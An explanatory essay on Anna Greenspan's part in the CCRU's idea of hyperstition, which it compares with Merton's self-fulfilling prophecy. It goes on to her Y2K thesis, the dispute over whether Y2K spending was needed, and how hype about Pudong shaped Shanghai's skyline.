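# Anna Greenspan on hyperstition: fictions that make themselves real

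## What hyperstition means and Anna Greenspan's part in developing it

A hyperstition is a fiction or idea whose circulation helps bring about what it describes. The standard example is cyberspace, a word the novelist William Gibson made up for his science fiction of the early 1980s. Over the next two decades, engineers and investors built a network that people called by that name. The term hyperstition comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group of theorists and artists that formed at the University of Warwick, in England, in 1995. Anna Greenspan helped found the group as a graduate student. She is now an associate professor of media at NYU Shanghai and, according to the biography on her website, a director of its Center of AI and Culture. It is hard to establish how much of the idea is hers, largely because the group made a principle of hiding who wrote what.

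The CCRU began as a research unit for Sadie Plant, a theorist of technology and feminism whom Warwick had just hired. Plant left early in 1997, and Nick Land, a lecturer in continental philosophy with devoted student followers, took over. Members told the music journalist Simon Reynolds (2005), in *Simon’s interview with CCRU (1998)*, that their work disturbed the philosophy department, and the group withdrew to nearby Leamington Spa. They mixed the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari with cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), jungle music, cyberpunk novels and the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft. They ran conferences and published a pamphlet series, *Abstract Culture*. They enjoyed repeating what they said was the university's official position, that the CCRU "does not, has not, and will never exist".

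### The definition, taken apart

The CCRU's *Glossary* defines a hyperstition as an "element of effective culture that makes itself real", which it does "through fictional quantities functioning as time-travelling potentials". The entry also calls it a "coincidence intensifier" that makes "a call to the Old Ones", so only some parts of the definition could be true or false.

"Effective culture" means culture that has effects. The claim is that something exists, or exists sooner or in a different form, because people passed its description around. In principle, one can check this case by case by asking what would have happened if the story had never circulated. But the phrase "makes itself real" leaves out the people who do the work, such as readers who may build what a novel describes.

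The time travel can be read modestly or extravagantly. On the modest reading, people picture a future and act on that picture now, so an event that has not happened, and may never happen, already has effects. Deleuze calls this kind of thing "virtual", meaning that it is real and can have effects without having actually taken place. On the extravagant reading, the future itself acts on the present. Land seems to hold something close to this. *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, an Italian study of his philosophy of time, attributes to him the claims that the future is as much a given as the past and that it can interfere with the present. The usual examples can all be explained without the second reading, because in each of them the cause is an image that people already had in their heads.

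"Coincidence intensifier" is harder to interpret. Interviewed by Delphi Carstens in *Hyperstition* (2009), Land treated coincidences as signs of "an alien order of time". Read that way, the phrase is a claim about the universe, and he gave no evidence for it. The phrase could also describe ordinary psychology, though Land meant more than that. People who have an idea in mind notice whatever matches it and tell others about the matches, and the idea gains followers.

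The Old Ones are mythical beings from Lovecraft's stories, where they are ancient aliens waiting to return to Earth. The CCRU's glossary rewrote them as microbes that lost the planet when oxygen poisoned the atmosphere and are now coming back for it. The causal claim does not depend on them. They supply a mood and let the writers pretend that the real author is someone from outside human history.

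All these elements appear in the CCRU's *Lemurian Time War*, an essay about the novelist William Burroughs written as a spy story. An informant called William Kaye tells the CCRU that in 1958, in a private library in New York, Burroughs found an old illustrated book, *The Ghost Lemurs of Madagascar*, which he had not yet written. He would publish it in *Omni* magazine in 1987, but the library's copy was in the handwriting of Captain Mission, a pirate of around 1700. A secret organisation, the Board, wants to seal this loop in time. The *Omni* story is real, but the CCRU invented Kaye and the library, and added solemn footnotes in which it doubts its own source. It also invented a history for its key word, which it credits to a fictional reading circle of the 1940s, the Cthulhu Club.

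The frame contains a fairly clear account of hyperstition, loosely defined as "fictions that make themselves real". Burroughs is the model because, according to Kaye, he wrote to change things and treated words as tools. Kaye distinguishes this from the postmodern attitude that the line between real and unreal does not matter. The line matters a great deal here because hyperstition is concerned with "degrees of realization", the stages by which something passes from talk into fact. Kaye also contrasts two kinds of story. The kind Burroughs called the One God Universe keeps its power only while people believe it and fail to notice that it is a story. A hyperstition is supposed to work through "positive unbelief", in which people treat every picture of reality as provisional and ask what they can do with it. The lemurs and the pirate are not evidence for any of this, and the authors hardly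 claim that they are.

### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

The sociologist Robert K. Merton had described the basic mechanism half a century earlier, in his 1948 essay on the self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people act on it. His example was a run on a bank. A rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, and depositors hurry to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so the bank fails. Merton required that the belief be false at the start.

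In the interview with Carstens, Land later defined hyperstition as "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component". In positive feedback, an effect strengthens its own cause, as when a microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker it feeds. In hyperstition, a story attracts money, the money builds part of what the story describes, and the partial result makes the story easier to believe. Besides cyberspace, Land gave the example of Jerusalem. Believers treated the city as holy and destined for a great role in history, and they devoted so much effort to it and fought over it so much that it came to have that role.

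An invented case shows the logic with numbers. A company needs money for a project, and a respected forecaster publishes the chance that it will succeed. Investors pay if the published figure is 0.6 or more. With their money the project succeeds with chance 0.9, and without it with chance 0.1. Write *p* for the published forecast and *f*(*p*) for the chance that results:

*f*(*p*) = 0.9 if *p* ≥ 0.6, and *f*(*p*) = 0.1 if *p* < 0.6.

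A forecast is right when *f*(*p*) = *p*, which happens at exactly two values, 0.1 and 0.9. If the forecaster publishes 0.5, the real chance drops to 0.1, and if the forecaster publishes 0.7, it rises to 0.9. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy therefore has two equally good answers, although publishing 0.9 gets the project funded and publishing 0.1 leaves it little chance of success. A good track record would not reveal this influence either. Over a hundred such projects, a forecaster who always publishes 0.9 will see about ninety succeed, and one who always publishes 0.1 will see about ten, so both will look perfectly calibrated.

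A warning can do the reverse and make itself false. Suppose a dam will fail with probability 0.8 if nobody repairs it and 0.05 if somebody does, and that engineers repair it whenever the published risk is 0.5 or more. Any forecast of 0.5 or more leads to a repair, which lowers the risk to 0.05, while any lower forecast leaves the risk at 0.8, so no single forecast can be accurate. This is a self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that fails because people act on it, and the dam's survival is a poor reason to call the warning foolish. The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing the risk both with and without repair. The Y2K computer bug, the subject of Greenspan's doctoral thesis, poses this problem on a very large scale.

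So far hyperstition looks like a new name for Merton's idea, and Land nearly conceded this when he called it an experimental science "of self-fulfilling prophecies". One defender, a writer for the magazine 421, dismisses the bank run as a mere confusion about causes and insists that hyperstition "goes further". If that means the future acts on the past, the answer is weak for the reason already given.

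A better answer is that a fiction can steer what people do without anyone believing it. Nobody took Gibson's novels for news, whereas Merton's depositors believe the rumour about their bank. This difference is real but smaller than it looks, because depositors may know that the bank is sound and still withdraw their money when others do.

The claim that a fiction can supply the idea for something new holds up better. A rumour about a bank makes an already familiar event more likely, whereas a novel can introduce something nobody had a word for, giving engineers a goal and investors a name for what they are funding. In *The Hegemony of Hyperstition*, Khôra Hawthorne Martel (2021) gives the example of the smartphone app, which was unthinkable for most of history, then became imaginable as science fiction, and is now part of everyday life. This seems to add a little to Merton's account.

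The concept is still imprecise. Martel, who is sympathetic to it, calls the theory underdeveloped and sees a weakness in how everything can become an example. The CCRU invited this criticism when it declared, in a 2001 message reprinted in its *Writings 1997-2003* (2015), that there is "no difference in principle between a universe, a religion, and a hoax". Most fictions never come true, and a theory of hyperstition should let us predict which ones will. Land said only that this takes "favorable" circumstances, whose nature "requires further investigation". He also didn't show how much less money the internet would have attracted if Gibson had never written. In the invented example, the favourable circumstances are at least visible: investors who watch the forecast, a threshold at which they act, and a project that money can rescue.

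### What Greenspan signed

Greenspan came to Warwick in the year the CCRU began. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists a master's degree in continental philosophy there (1995–1996) and then a doctorate in "Philosophy & Cybernetic Culture" (1997–2000), and it names her as a founding member of the CCRU. She then held a postdoctoral fellowship in Canada, and she has taught in Shanghai since 2004. Expected futures became a theme of her work on the city.

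Greenspan is one of the earliest people linked to the word hyperstition. She lists a presentation called "Lemurian Hyperstition", dated February and March 1999, at Syzygy, an exhibition that the CCRU and the artists' collective Orphan Drift put on at Beaconsfield, an arts space in London. She lists five presentations from her CCRU years, dated between 1996 and 2001, and marks all but this one "with Ccru". She may have given it alone, or she may have just left the words out. The entry shows that she was using the term in public under her own name, but since only the title is on record, it doesn't show what she took the term to mean.

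Greenspan lists the "Cyberhype" columns as work with the CCRU. They ran in 2000 and 2001 in *Mute*, a British magazine about culture and technology. The CCRU used the title's term elsewhere too, and in a text about its own prehistory it described itself as turning into a "rumour mill" and an agency of cyber-hype. Greenspan also lists herself as co-editor of the group's collected writings, published in 2015.

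The foreword to that collection shows how hard it is to credit her, or anybody, with a particular idea. The CCRU's editors wrote that nobody is in a position "to accept attribution" for the group's work, "nor has there ever been". The group held this policy from early on, and its 2001 message described it as an experiment in "collective production, anonymity, and masks". Some of the masks had nobody in particular behind them, such as Iris Carver and Linda Trent, two invented authors to whom the CCRU attributed a good deal of its writing. In a mock review of the group's own *Digital Hyperstition*, Carver and Trent say they doubt the names on the contents page, including those of two real people, Steve Goodman and Ron Eglash.

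When a group writes anonymously like this, credit tends to go to whoever is already famous. Simon O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*, writes that Land coined the term. Armen Avanessian and Anke Hennig, in *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?*, credit the CCRU as a whole and describe the word as a blend of "hype" and "superstition". Martel derives it from "hyper" and calls its origins "cloudy". No document establishes who coined the word, and the group would probably have thought the question mistaken.

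Later readers have also arguably lost sight of the women in the group. Peter Heft, who edited the CCRU's *Abstract Culture* (2024), reports that Robin Mackay, a former member, recalls a feminist impulse towards "depersonalization" that ran alongside the Lovecraft material, or even came before it. Heft concedes that anyone who knows only the collected writings, a book of texts written under the group's name, might take the CCRU for a boys' club. The pamphlets he reprinted also contain signed essays, including "Amphibious Maidens" (1998) by Greenspan, Luciana Parisi and Suzanne Livingston.

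The only substantial remark by Greenspan that a visitor recorded in those years concerns Gothic Materialism, an idea related to hyperstition. She told Reynolds that this was the group's name for its interest in whatever crosses between living and inorganic matter. She pointed out that the earth's core is iron, as is part of our blood, and said the goal was to connect with that metal core. She identified it with Deleuze and Guattari's "Body-without-Organs", a state of unformed energy, which she said the group took as an ethical command. The remark shows that she was closely involved in the CCRU's thinking, but not that she originated hyperstition.

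Her CV helps with a disputed date. According to an often repeated account, Land defined the word in 1995, in a publication called the Catacomic. That date seems to go back to an essay by Carstens on the Orphan Drift Archive site, which cites "Catacomic (1995:1)". But Greenspan dates the Catacomic to 1999, and its full title, "Digital Unlife: Meshed: A Syzygy Catacomic", ties it to the exhibition. According to the collective's own record, Orphan Drift Archive's *Syzygy*, the show ran from 26 February to 28 March 1999, and the Catacomic came out with it. *Digital Hyperstition*, which contains the glossary according to the publisher's description at Fonts In Use, followed that spring. So the definition dates from 1999. The word is slightly older, since the CCRU dated *Cybergothic Hyperstition*, a piece signed by Iris Carver, to 1998. The CCRU started in 1995, which may explain the error.

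### The Hyperstition blog

By 2004 the members had scattered, and some tried to continue the discussion online. Mark Fisher, a CCRU member who later became well known as a cultural critic, announced their blog on 19 June in k-punk's *Hyperstition Blog* (2004), a post on his own site. The opening posts came from the Iranian writer Reza Negarestani and the fictional Linda Trent of "Miskatonic Virtual University". Fisher promised posts from Land, Greenspan and Steve Goodman, and recommended *Lemurian Time War* to newcomers. A reader commenting on Technoccult's *Hyperstition*, a notice of the launch, listed Greenspan among the current contributors, along with Livingston, her co-author on "Amphibious Maidens".

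The discussion started from texts that the organisers pointed readers to. In one, which Technoccult quotes, the author compares hyperstition to marketing hype and distinguishes it from religious faith: "Hype actually makes things happen, and uses belief as a positive power." Another, "Polytics", was on Negarestani's site, and a commenter named Reza linked to it beneath Fisher's announcement. O'Sullivan quotes it at length. "Polytics" calls for practitioners to credit every discovery and theory to made-up people and cultures, to bring about a "positive destruction of identity, authority and credibility". It also calls for unbelief, a practical scepticism towards any unified system of thought, whether religious dogma, political ideology or common sense.

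These two positions conflict, since hype depends on belief and "Polytics" requires giving belief up. They are compatible only if the audience believes while the practitioner stays uncommitted. That would also describe a good salesman, and it leaves open what the practitioner owes the audience.

Greenspan's view of all this is unknown. The blog's old address no longer opens, and no post signed by her has been found. It is unclear whether she ever wrote one or how the blog ended.

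## The Y2K computer bug: effects of a disaster that did not happen

Greenspan wrote her doctoral thesis while governments and companies were preparing for Y2K, a bug that would make computers storing years as two digits read 2000 as 1900. By the time she finished, the date had passed and very little had broken. In *Capitalism's Transcendental Time Machine*, Greenspan (2000) argued that Y2K was still an important event because people had spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing for a catastrophe that never took place.

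Greenspan signed the thesis alone, though she thanked the CCRU for its help, and most of it explains other philosophers. The word "hyperstition" does not appear in the introduction, the conclusion or the chapter on Y2K, so reading that chapter as a study of hyperstition is an interpretation. It is an awkward one because the Y2K warnings did not come true.

### Measured time and the time of events

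According to Greenspan, ancient philosophers identified time with the movements of the heavens, but Immanuel Kant separated the two in 1781. He argued that time is a form the mind gives to experience, so we perceive everything as before, after or together with something else. Time itself stays the same while things change in it.

Greenspan finds the same separation in the history of the clock. The days of a calendar differ with the seasons and festivals, but the hours on a clock are all alike. An employer can therefore buy labour by the hour, and a bank can charge interest by the year. This equation, "time = money", works across the world only if everyone uses the same units, which came from the Gregorian calendar and from time zones counted from Greenwich.

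Kant thought that the form of time came before all history, because history happens in time, but on Greenspan's reading of Karl Marx, history produced the modern form of time. Greenspan wanted to describe changes that happen to time, such as the spread of the clock, without simply taking one side.

She found a way in the work of Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who distinguish Chronos from Aeon. Chronos is measured time, made of successive moments. Aeon is the time of events that belong to no single moment, which they describe as "a simultaneous too-late and too-early". A friendship, for example, may end on no particular day, and the friends may notice only afterwards, but it still ended and that had consequences. For Greenspan, Aeon replaces the eternity of religion, but it is part of this world, not a realm above it.

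### From two digits to a "virtual catastrophe"

Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved space by writing dates with six digits instead of eight. According to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, programmers expected the resulting difficulty to disappear as owners replaced their machines.

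When a program stores years as two digits, the year after 99 is 00, because 99 + 1 = 100 and there is no room for the 1. To find the age of someone born in 1965, the program subtracts 65 from the current year. In 1999 it correctly gets 99 − 65 = 34, but in 2000 it gets 00 − 65 = −65 instead of 35. Interest calculations fail in the same way. A year's simple interest on $1,000 at 5 per cent is $50, but if the year runs from 1999 to 2000, the program calculates a term of 00 − 99 = −99 years and interest of −$4,950.

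Greenspan then traces how far the fault could spread. Companies tended to add new programs on top of old code and connect their systems to other people's, so the area at risk came to seem almost unlimited, including payrolls, air traffic control, weapons, hospitals and power plants. The date also happened to be 2000, and some American Christians thought the bug was what would bring about Armageddon. Some survivalists sold their city homes and moved to the hills with food and firewood.

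Greenspan points out that there was little reason to give the date this meaning. The Book of Revelation does not mention the year 2000. The calendar also goes straight from 1 BC to AD 1, so two thousand years were complete only at the end of 2000. She concludes that people were mostly excited by the row of zeros. Her evidence is a quotation from a writer in *Time* magazine who compared the moment to an odometer turning over, which is suggestive but weak support.

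Meanwhile the repairs went ahead. In the summer of 1999 a group of international financial institutions ran their systems as though it were already 2000, which Greenspan calls simulated time travel. Midnight on 31 December passed with no plane crashes, blackouts or riots. People were relieved, then rather contemptuous, and many decided the threat had been a hoax.

In a footnote, Greenspan considers four answers to the question of when Y2K happened, none of them midnight on 31 December 1999. It may have happened in the early days of computing, when programmers adopted two-digit years and nobody foresaw the result. It may have happened in the early 1990s, when banks, armies and companies began to see that they would have to act, or in 1999, when the coverage and the panic peaked. Or the answer may lie in the future, if historians come to use Y2K to mark changes that nobody could yet see.

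Greenspan herself concludes that Y2K has no single date and belongs to Aeon. It was a "virtual catastrophe" in Deleuze's sense, one with real effects, and these were ordinary and measurable. She is particularly struck that people paid to correct a date, when they usually pay for a length of time, such as an hour's work or a year's loan. They weighed the bill against what an error might cost them.

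She also describes Y2K as "a future that acts on the present" and quotes Deleuze and Guattari on "reverse causalities". The modest reading is enough here too, since anyone who knew how programs stored years could work out decades ahead what would follow 99. The question of when Y2K happened is also easier once we separate the fault, the warning, the repair campaign and the feared disaster that the word covers. Greenspan can still fairly say that the warning and the campaign make no sense without the disaster, which has no date because it never occurred.

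### The CCRU's calendar with a year zero

Much of Greenspan's chapter overlaps with what the CCRU had already published. *Y2paniK*, a piece in *Digital Hyperstition* signed "Melanie Newton", attributes the excitement to "a raw decimal delirium indifferent to creed", and Greenspan attributes it to "a decimal delirium indifferent to creed". Both texts compare Y2K to a bomb so perfect that the timer is the bomb, and both explain in nearly the same words why the date had no Christian significance. Greenspan's bibliography does not list Newton. Greenspan may have helped write the earlier piece or borrowed from it, or both texts may draw on phrases that the whole group used.

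They also share the idea that computers had started a calendar of their own. *K-O Counter-Cultures* (1998), the abstract of a talk at an electronic art symposium whose archive names no presenter, already claims that two-digit dates had made computers the register of a new calendar, "starting with a year zero". On this view, the repairs were a campaign for "Gregorian Restoration", which would force computers back onto the calendar introduced by a sixteenth-century pope. Newton repeats the phrase, and Greenspan makes a similar case more soberly in a footnote, calling the attempt at compliance "a geo-political strategy".

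This misdescribes the machines, though it is quite good as a joke about who gets to decide what year it is. The programs assumed a 19 in front of every year, as Greenspan notes, so 00 meant 1900, an ordinary Gregorian year. Some repairs also kept the two-digit years, so they did not suppress the supposed rival calendar. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, mentions one such method, windowing, in which programmers choose a pivot year. If the pivot is 30, the program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999.

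Newton went further on hyperstition than Greenspan did in the thesis, writing of the "self-fulfilling dynamics of millennial threat" and that "panic is creation". In Newton's account, the panic would feed on itself and might lead to a general market collapse. Newton put the cost at "$3.6 trillion and counting", about seven times the highest worldwide figure in the Senate committee's final report.

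No collapse came. In the CCRU's *What Didn't Happen at the Millennium?*, the invented author Iris Carver looks back from 2004 and finds the anticlimax "strangely artificial, as if it were screening something out". If an uneventful midnight is a sign of something hidden, then nothing that happened that night could have counted against the idea.

### Did the warnings prevent the disaster?

The Y2K prediction may have prompted the repairs that kept it from coming true, which would make it the most expensive self-defeating prophecy on record. Or people may have spent heavily to prevent a disaster that was never going to happen.

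The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem took the first view, judging that the spending had been necessary. It put American spending at about $100 billion, including some $8.5 billion by the federal government, and cited worldwide estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion. It listed hundreds of faults, most of them minor, including late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies, trouble with a spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. The committee was hardly neutral, since it had held 35 hearings partly to get people to act.

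The Australian economist John Quiggin had said before 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argued that most of the money spent on preparations was wasted, including most of an estimated A$12 billion in Australia. He thought it would have been enough to "fix on failure", that is, to wait and repair whatever broke, except in a few critical systems. Italy, one of his main examples, repaired only critical systems, and its official Y2K body first met in February 1999. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but little went wrong there.

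The comparison also holds across a larger group of countries. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which operated under United Nations auspices with World Bank money, calculated spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each. Its index runs from $318 for Sweden to $2 for Bulgaria, and the Center found no significant difference in outcomes between countries that started early and those that started late. Greenspan compared Russia and China, which seemed to have done little, with the United States and Britain, and thought it "highly improbable" that repairs explained why so little went wrong.

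That inference is too quick, because some of the low spenders did work on their systems. In 1996 people expected repairs to cost one or two dollars per line of code, and more than four dollars by 1998. Instead, the price fell to a few pennies as automatic tools improved. If Sweden had paid a dollar a line and Bulgaria three cents, the price alone would account for a 33-fold difference. The index shows a 159-fold difference, so about a fivefold gap would remain. Late starters also learned from others which devices they could ignore, and some set their clocks back for the time being.

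Quiggin replied that if copying other countries was so cheap, Australia could have waited and copied them too. That seems right for any one country, but not for all of them, since somebody had to write the tools and test the devices first.

The count of failures is also unreliable. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the Center's website, though news services had reported many incidents in those countries. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. People could have hidden small failures, such as a botched payroll, but not a national blackout.

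Quiggin also argues from what happened in 1999. Many systems deal with future dates, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35 per cent of failures to come in 1999, which left about twice as many for later. No critical system was known to have failed in 1999, so Gartner's ratio gave no reason to expect critical failures later. This is a good argument against starting new repairs late in 1999, but a weaker one against the earlier repairs, which may have helped prevent failures that year.

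Both explanations are probably right, but about different machines. In large organisations with old software, the warnings seem to have prompted repairs that prevented the predicted failures. In a comment on *Y2K*, a blog post Quiggin wrote 25 years after the event, a software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems said the team had found faults affecting pathology services for millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin accepted there that programmers in such places had fixed plenty of bugs.

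Forecasts for the chips built into lifts, vehicles and factory equipment were badly wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent, at least two thousand times fewer. Repairs can hardly explain the difference, since the lower figure came from testing before the date arrived. Small businesses also had few reported failures, although surveys had found many of them unprepared.

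If officials overspent, it is easy to see why. Quiggin points out that anyone who recommended waiting would get little credit if all went well and a lot of blame if it did not. Recommending repairs was safe, because if midnight passed without trouble, the repairs would appear to have worked. Determining whether officials overspent would require an estimate of the damage with and without the repairs, as with the dam. Australia's 17-page official account contains no such estimate.

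### What the expectation did

Fear of Y2K could have set off the kind of bank run Merton described even if every computer worked. Australia's Treasury advised that the greatest immediate threat "would appear to be loss of business and consumer confidence", according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported some stockpiling, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day. Officials had to alarm organisations enough to get the repairs done while keeping everybody else calm. The Center said public confidence became their main concern in the last months of 1999. Newton was right that panic could create some of what people feared, but overestimated how far it would go.

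Greenspan rejected both of the usual explanations. She doubted that repairs had solved the problem, and she found it "even more preposterous" that the computer industry had conspired to invent it. She did not consider the more ordinary possibility that the danger was real in some systems and overstated in others, and that officials were cautious and no one conspired. But her account adds to the argument over waste the point that the expectation had effects whether or not it was accurate. Nearly all of these effects would be missing from a record of what broke at midnight. Companies scrapped old machines because of the expectation, and many made the first proper inventory of their own systems.

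Evidence could weaken that claim. The US Commerce Department thought that some of the spending might have been on purchases that companies would have made later anyway. If most of it was, the expectation affected the timing of the spending more than the amount. It is harder to say what could count against the idea that Y2K belongs to Aeon, since one could say the same of any widely feared disaster that didn't happen.

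Greenspan also suggested, more boldly, that Y2K might turn out to mark the "year zero" of cyberspace time, and she said that only the future could test this. So far, the evidence does not support it. Computers already had their own way of counting time, as the foreword to the 2023 edition of her thesis explains. Unix time, which dates from the early 1970s, counts the seconds since the start of 1970, and it did not reset to zero in 2000. Systems that store the count in 32 bits, with one bit for the sign, can count up to 2,147,483,647 seconds, or about 68 years, so they will run out in 2038.

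## Shanghai and China: how images of the future shape what gets built

Governments and companies spent heavily to prevent a Y2K disaster. In Shanghai, Greenspan studied the opposite case, a city whose officials advertised a future they wanted and then tried to build it. In 2006 she wrote an article about the city for Asia Times, which she lists as "Shanghai. the Becoming Thing: Believe the Hype?" She answers that question more fully in *The Power of Spectacle* (Greenspan, 2012), where she argues that hype about Shanghai "has produced some very real results". Her main example is Pudong, the district of skyscrapers across the Huangpu River from the old city centre. Her argument is close to the CCRU's idea of hyperstition, but the essay never uses the word.

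### From drawings to towers

In 1990 Pudong was a flat stretch of factories, shacks and farmland. Shanghai's planners wanted a business district there that would overshadow the Bund, the row of colonial-era buildings across the river. They needed Beijing's approval before they could persuade investors. According to Places Journal's *Head of the Dragon*, the city lobbied the central government for years and got approval in 1990.

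In 1993 Zhu Rongji, the former mayor, announced an international competition to design Lujiazui, the core of the new district. Teams led by Richard Rogers, Toyo Ito, Massimiliano Fuksas and Dominique Perrault submitted detailed plans. Officials rejected all four and gave the job to a local planning institute, which borrowed elements from several of them. Greenspan, following the researcher Kris Olds, thinks the competition had still served its main purpose, because the city could now put famous architects' drawings in its brochures. Olds found that as soon as the competition opened, Pudong's reputation changed from that of an old industrial area to that of a high-tech city in the making.

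The city courted investors with pictures of buildings that nobody ever built, but the general claim that Pudong would become a financial centre came true. Adrian Smith, who designed the first of the three tallest towers, told Places Journal that its purpose was to give property developers "a comfort level" about the district's future. Developers have more reason to build when they expect others to build too, much as the investors in the invented forecast example pay only when they expect success.

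For years there was far more space than anyone needed. According to an article from about 1998 on a Nippon Foundation website, office vacancy averaged 40 per cent, apparently across Shanghai, and was perhaps 70 per cent in some districts. Rents had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent in a year. In August 2006, the Mail & Guardian's *Tiger, tiger burning too bright* reported that a luxury development on the Pudong waterfront had sold none of its 74 apartments in the ten months since it opened.

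Foreign investors still came. The Moscow Times' *As China Builds Its Dreams Some Fear a Bubble* reported that Morgan Stanley had bought about $700 million of commercial property in Shanghai in a single year. The Japanese developer Minoru Mori was spending nearly $1 billion on the Shanghai World Financial Center, a tower in Pudong that was completed in 2008. Places Journal later described the financial district as almost completely built out, although the finished buildings may still have lacked tenants.

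Xu Kuangdi, a later mayor, answered complaints about overbuilding by comparing Pudong to a suit bought a few sizes too big for a growing boy. A suit doesn't affect how much a boy grows, but companies probably came to Pudong partly because other companies had. If Greenspan is right about hype, the overbuilding helped Pudong grow.

Once built, the towers advertised the city better than the drawings had. Greenspan describes a pair of photographs that keeps circulating online, showing low-rise Pudong in 1990 beside its neon skyline in 2010. In *The future arrives earlier in Palo Alto*, by Greenspan, Menon and colleagues (2016), the historian Jeffrey Wasserstrom points out that film-makers used Pudong for the city of the future in *Code 46* and for a future Los Angeles in *Her*. He adds that other cities are trying to copy parts of Shanghai. Visitors to Expo 2010, the world's fair that Shanghai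 held to show off its progress, could see Pudong from the fairgrounds, and Wasserstrom thought the skyline made the pavilions look less futuristic.

Shanghai attracted people as well as money. Greenspan describes rural traders seeking their fortunes on the city's streets, and official figures for 2008 counted a third of its residents as migrants from elsewhere in China. Most presumably came for work. Places Journal suggests that the wish to live in China's greatest city also mattered, but nobody has measured how much.

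### Would Pudong exist without the story?

State power could explain most of this even if images of the future had no effect. At a meeting on the Bund, a Wall Street executive asked Zhu what he would do about the people living in Pudong, and Zhu replied, "We'll move them." The authorities moved 300,000 people, some of them by force. They leased the cleared land to developers and put the proceeds into infrastructure, spending more than $10 billion on Pudong in the first decade. State-run banks built towers there because officials told them to. From 1996, anyone who bought a Pudong apartment worth at least $60,000 also got a permit to live in Shanghai, so policy created some of the demand.

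The timing also weakens the case that the image got Pudong built. Beijing repeatedly rejected Shanghai's plans for the area during the 1980s. According to Places Journal, it gave way because the city's leaders had kept order during the protests of 1989. The planners' vision was much the same before and after, so the change in politics seems to have been decisive.

Dongtan, a planned eco-city on an island near Shanghai, was widely publicised but never finished. It was to house some 50,000 people by 2010 and eventually half a million, with renewable energy and no petrol cars. An early article in Dialogue Earth called it "a vision that is actually being realised". According to Euromoney's *Dongtan*, British prime minister Gordon Brown and Shanghai's mayor watched the signing of an agreement on eco-cities. But nobody had settled who would pay, and The Global Grid reports that this and a corruption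 scandal halted construction indefinitely. Dialogue Earth's *Why eco-cities fail* later discussed Julie Sze's *Fantasy Islands*, a book about the project's "failed promise".

*Shanghai's Urban Future* (Greenspan, 2014) contains a reply. Greenspan argues that no single visionary controlled Pudong as Haussmann had controlled the rebuilding of Paris. The district grew up as China's planned economy was opening to markets that officials could not fully direct. They could order a state bank to move across the river, but they had to persuade Morgan Stanley to come. She also quotes the scholar Non Arkaraprasertkul, who says that Lujiazui had enough land to build outwards, but its planners built upwards for the symbolism. State power and land leases explain how the city cleared and paid for the district, but they explain much less about why it is so tall or why it faces the Bund.

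This makes it plausible that the image shaped Pudong and brought in some of the foreign money, but it doesn't show how much. Greenspan cites the researcher Yawei Chen, who found that Shanghai was notoriously unattractive to investors before Pudong and that this changed within 15 years. But the city was also building bridges and offering tax incentives during those years, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from those of the brochures.

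### What the skyline hides

Other critics accept that the image worked and object to what it concealed. The economist Milton Friedman saw early plans for Pudong in 1988 and called it a "statist monument for a dead pharaoh". The MIT economist Yasheng Huang called Shanghai "the world's most successful Potemkin metropolis", after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. He argues that Shanghai's growth favoured state companies and multinationals over the small rural businesses that had driven China's boom in the 1980s.

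Greenspan does not dispute Huang's history, but she thinks Shanghai has small businesses too, beneath the skyline. She borrows a distinction from the historian Fernand Braudel between capitalism, meaning large companies with privileges from the state, and the ordinary market of small traders. She thinks the showy skyline can protect the traders by giving officials something else to point to.

Her best example comes from the months before Expo, when the city ran a campaign against pirated films. DVD sellers filled the front of their shops with sweaters and bags, put in fake doors, and went on selling the same discs behind them. When Expo closed, they took the doors out. The display fooled hardly anyone, but it spared officials embarrassment. This looks rather like the CCRU's "unbelief", since the display worked without being believed, though Greenspan does not make the comparison.

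Such arrangements last only as long as officials want them to. Greenspan reports that city inspectors have beaten street vendors, leaving some with brain damage, and that clean-up campaigns have replaced street food with fast-food chains. In *The Quotidian and the Utopian of Techno Modernity*, Wang (2026) is more critical of such futures, arguing that the Chinese state and companies use visions of technological progress to align people's hopes with their own and to discipline workers. Greenspan is aware of the harm, but her essay gives more attention to what vendors can do near the towers than to the people who had to leave to make room for them.

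### Science fiction and unplanned futures

Greenspan's book *Shanghai Future* (2014) adds the city's past to the argument. In an extract published by The Globalist as *Shanghai* (2014), she writes that Shanghai was already a modern metropolis in the 1920s and 1930s, with art deco buildings and jazz, before invasion and revolution ended that period. The new city revives parts of the old one. Greenspan calls this a "temporal spiral", in which the city of the future "reaches back to the past" for what it needs to build itself now.

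The sentence recalls Aeon, the time of events in her thesis, but it doesn't require backward causation, because planners and developers knew about the old Shanghai and used it as a model for the new one. Nick Land makes a stronger claim in *Templexity* (2014), reprinted in *Visions of Futures Past*, by Land, Livingston and Greenspan (2024), where he calls the city "a time machine". But he also says there that the real thing cannot be time travel. He means that a process whose results feed back into it can look as though it caused itself.

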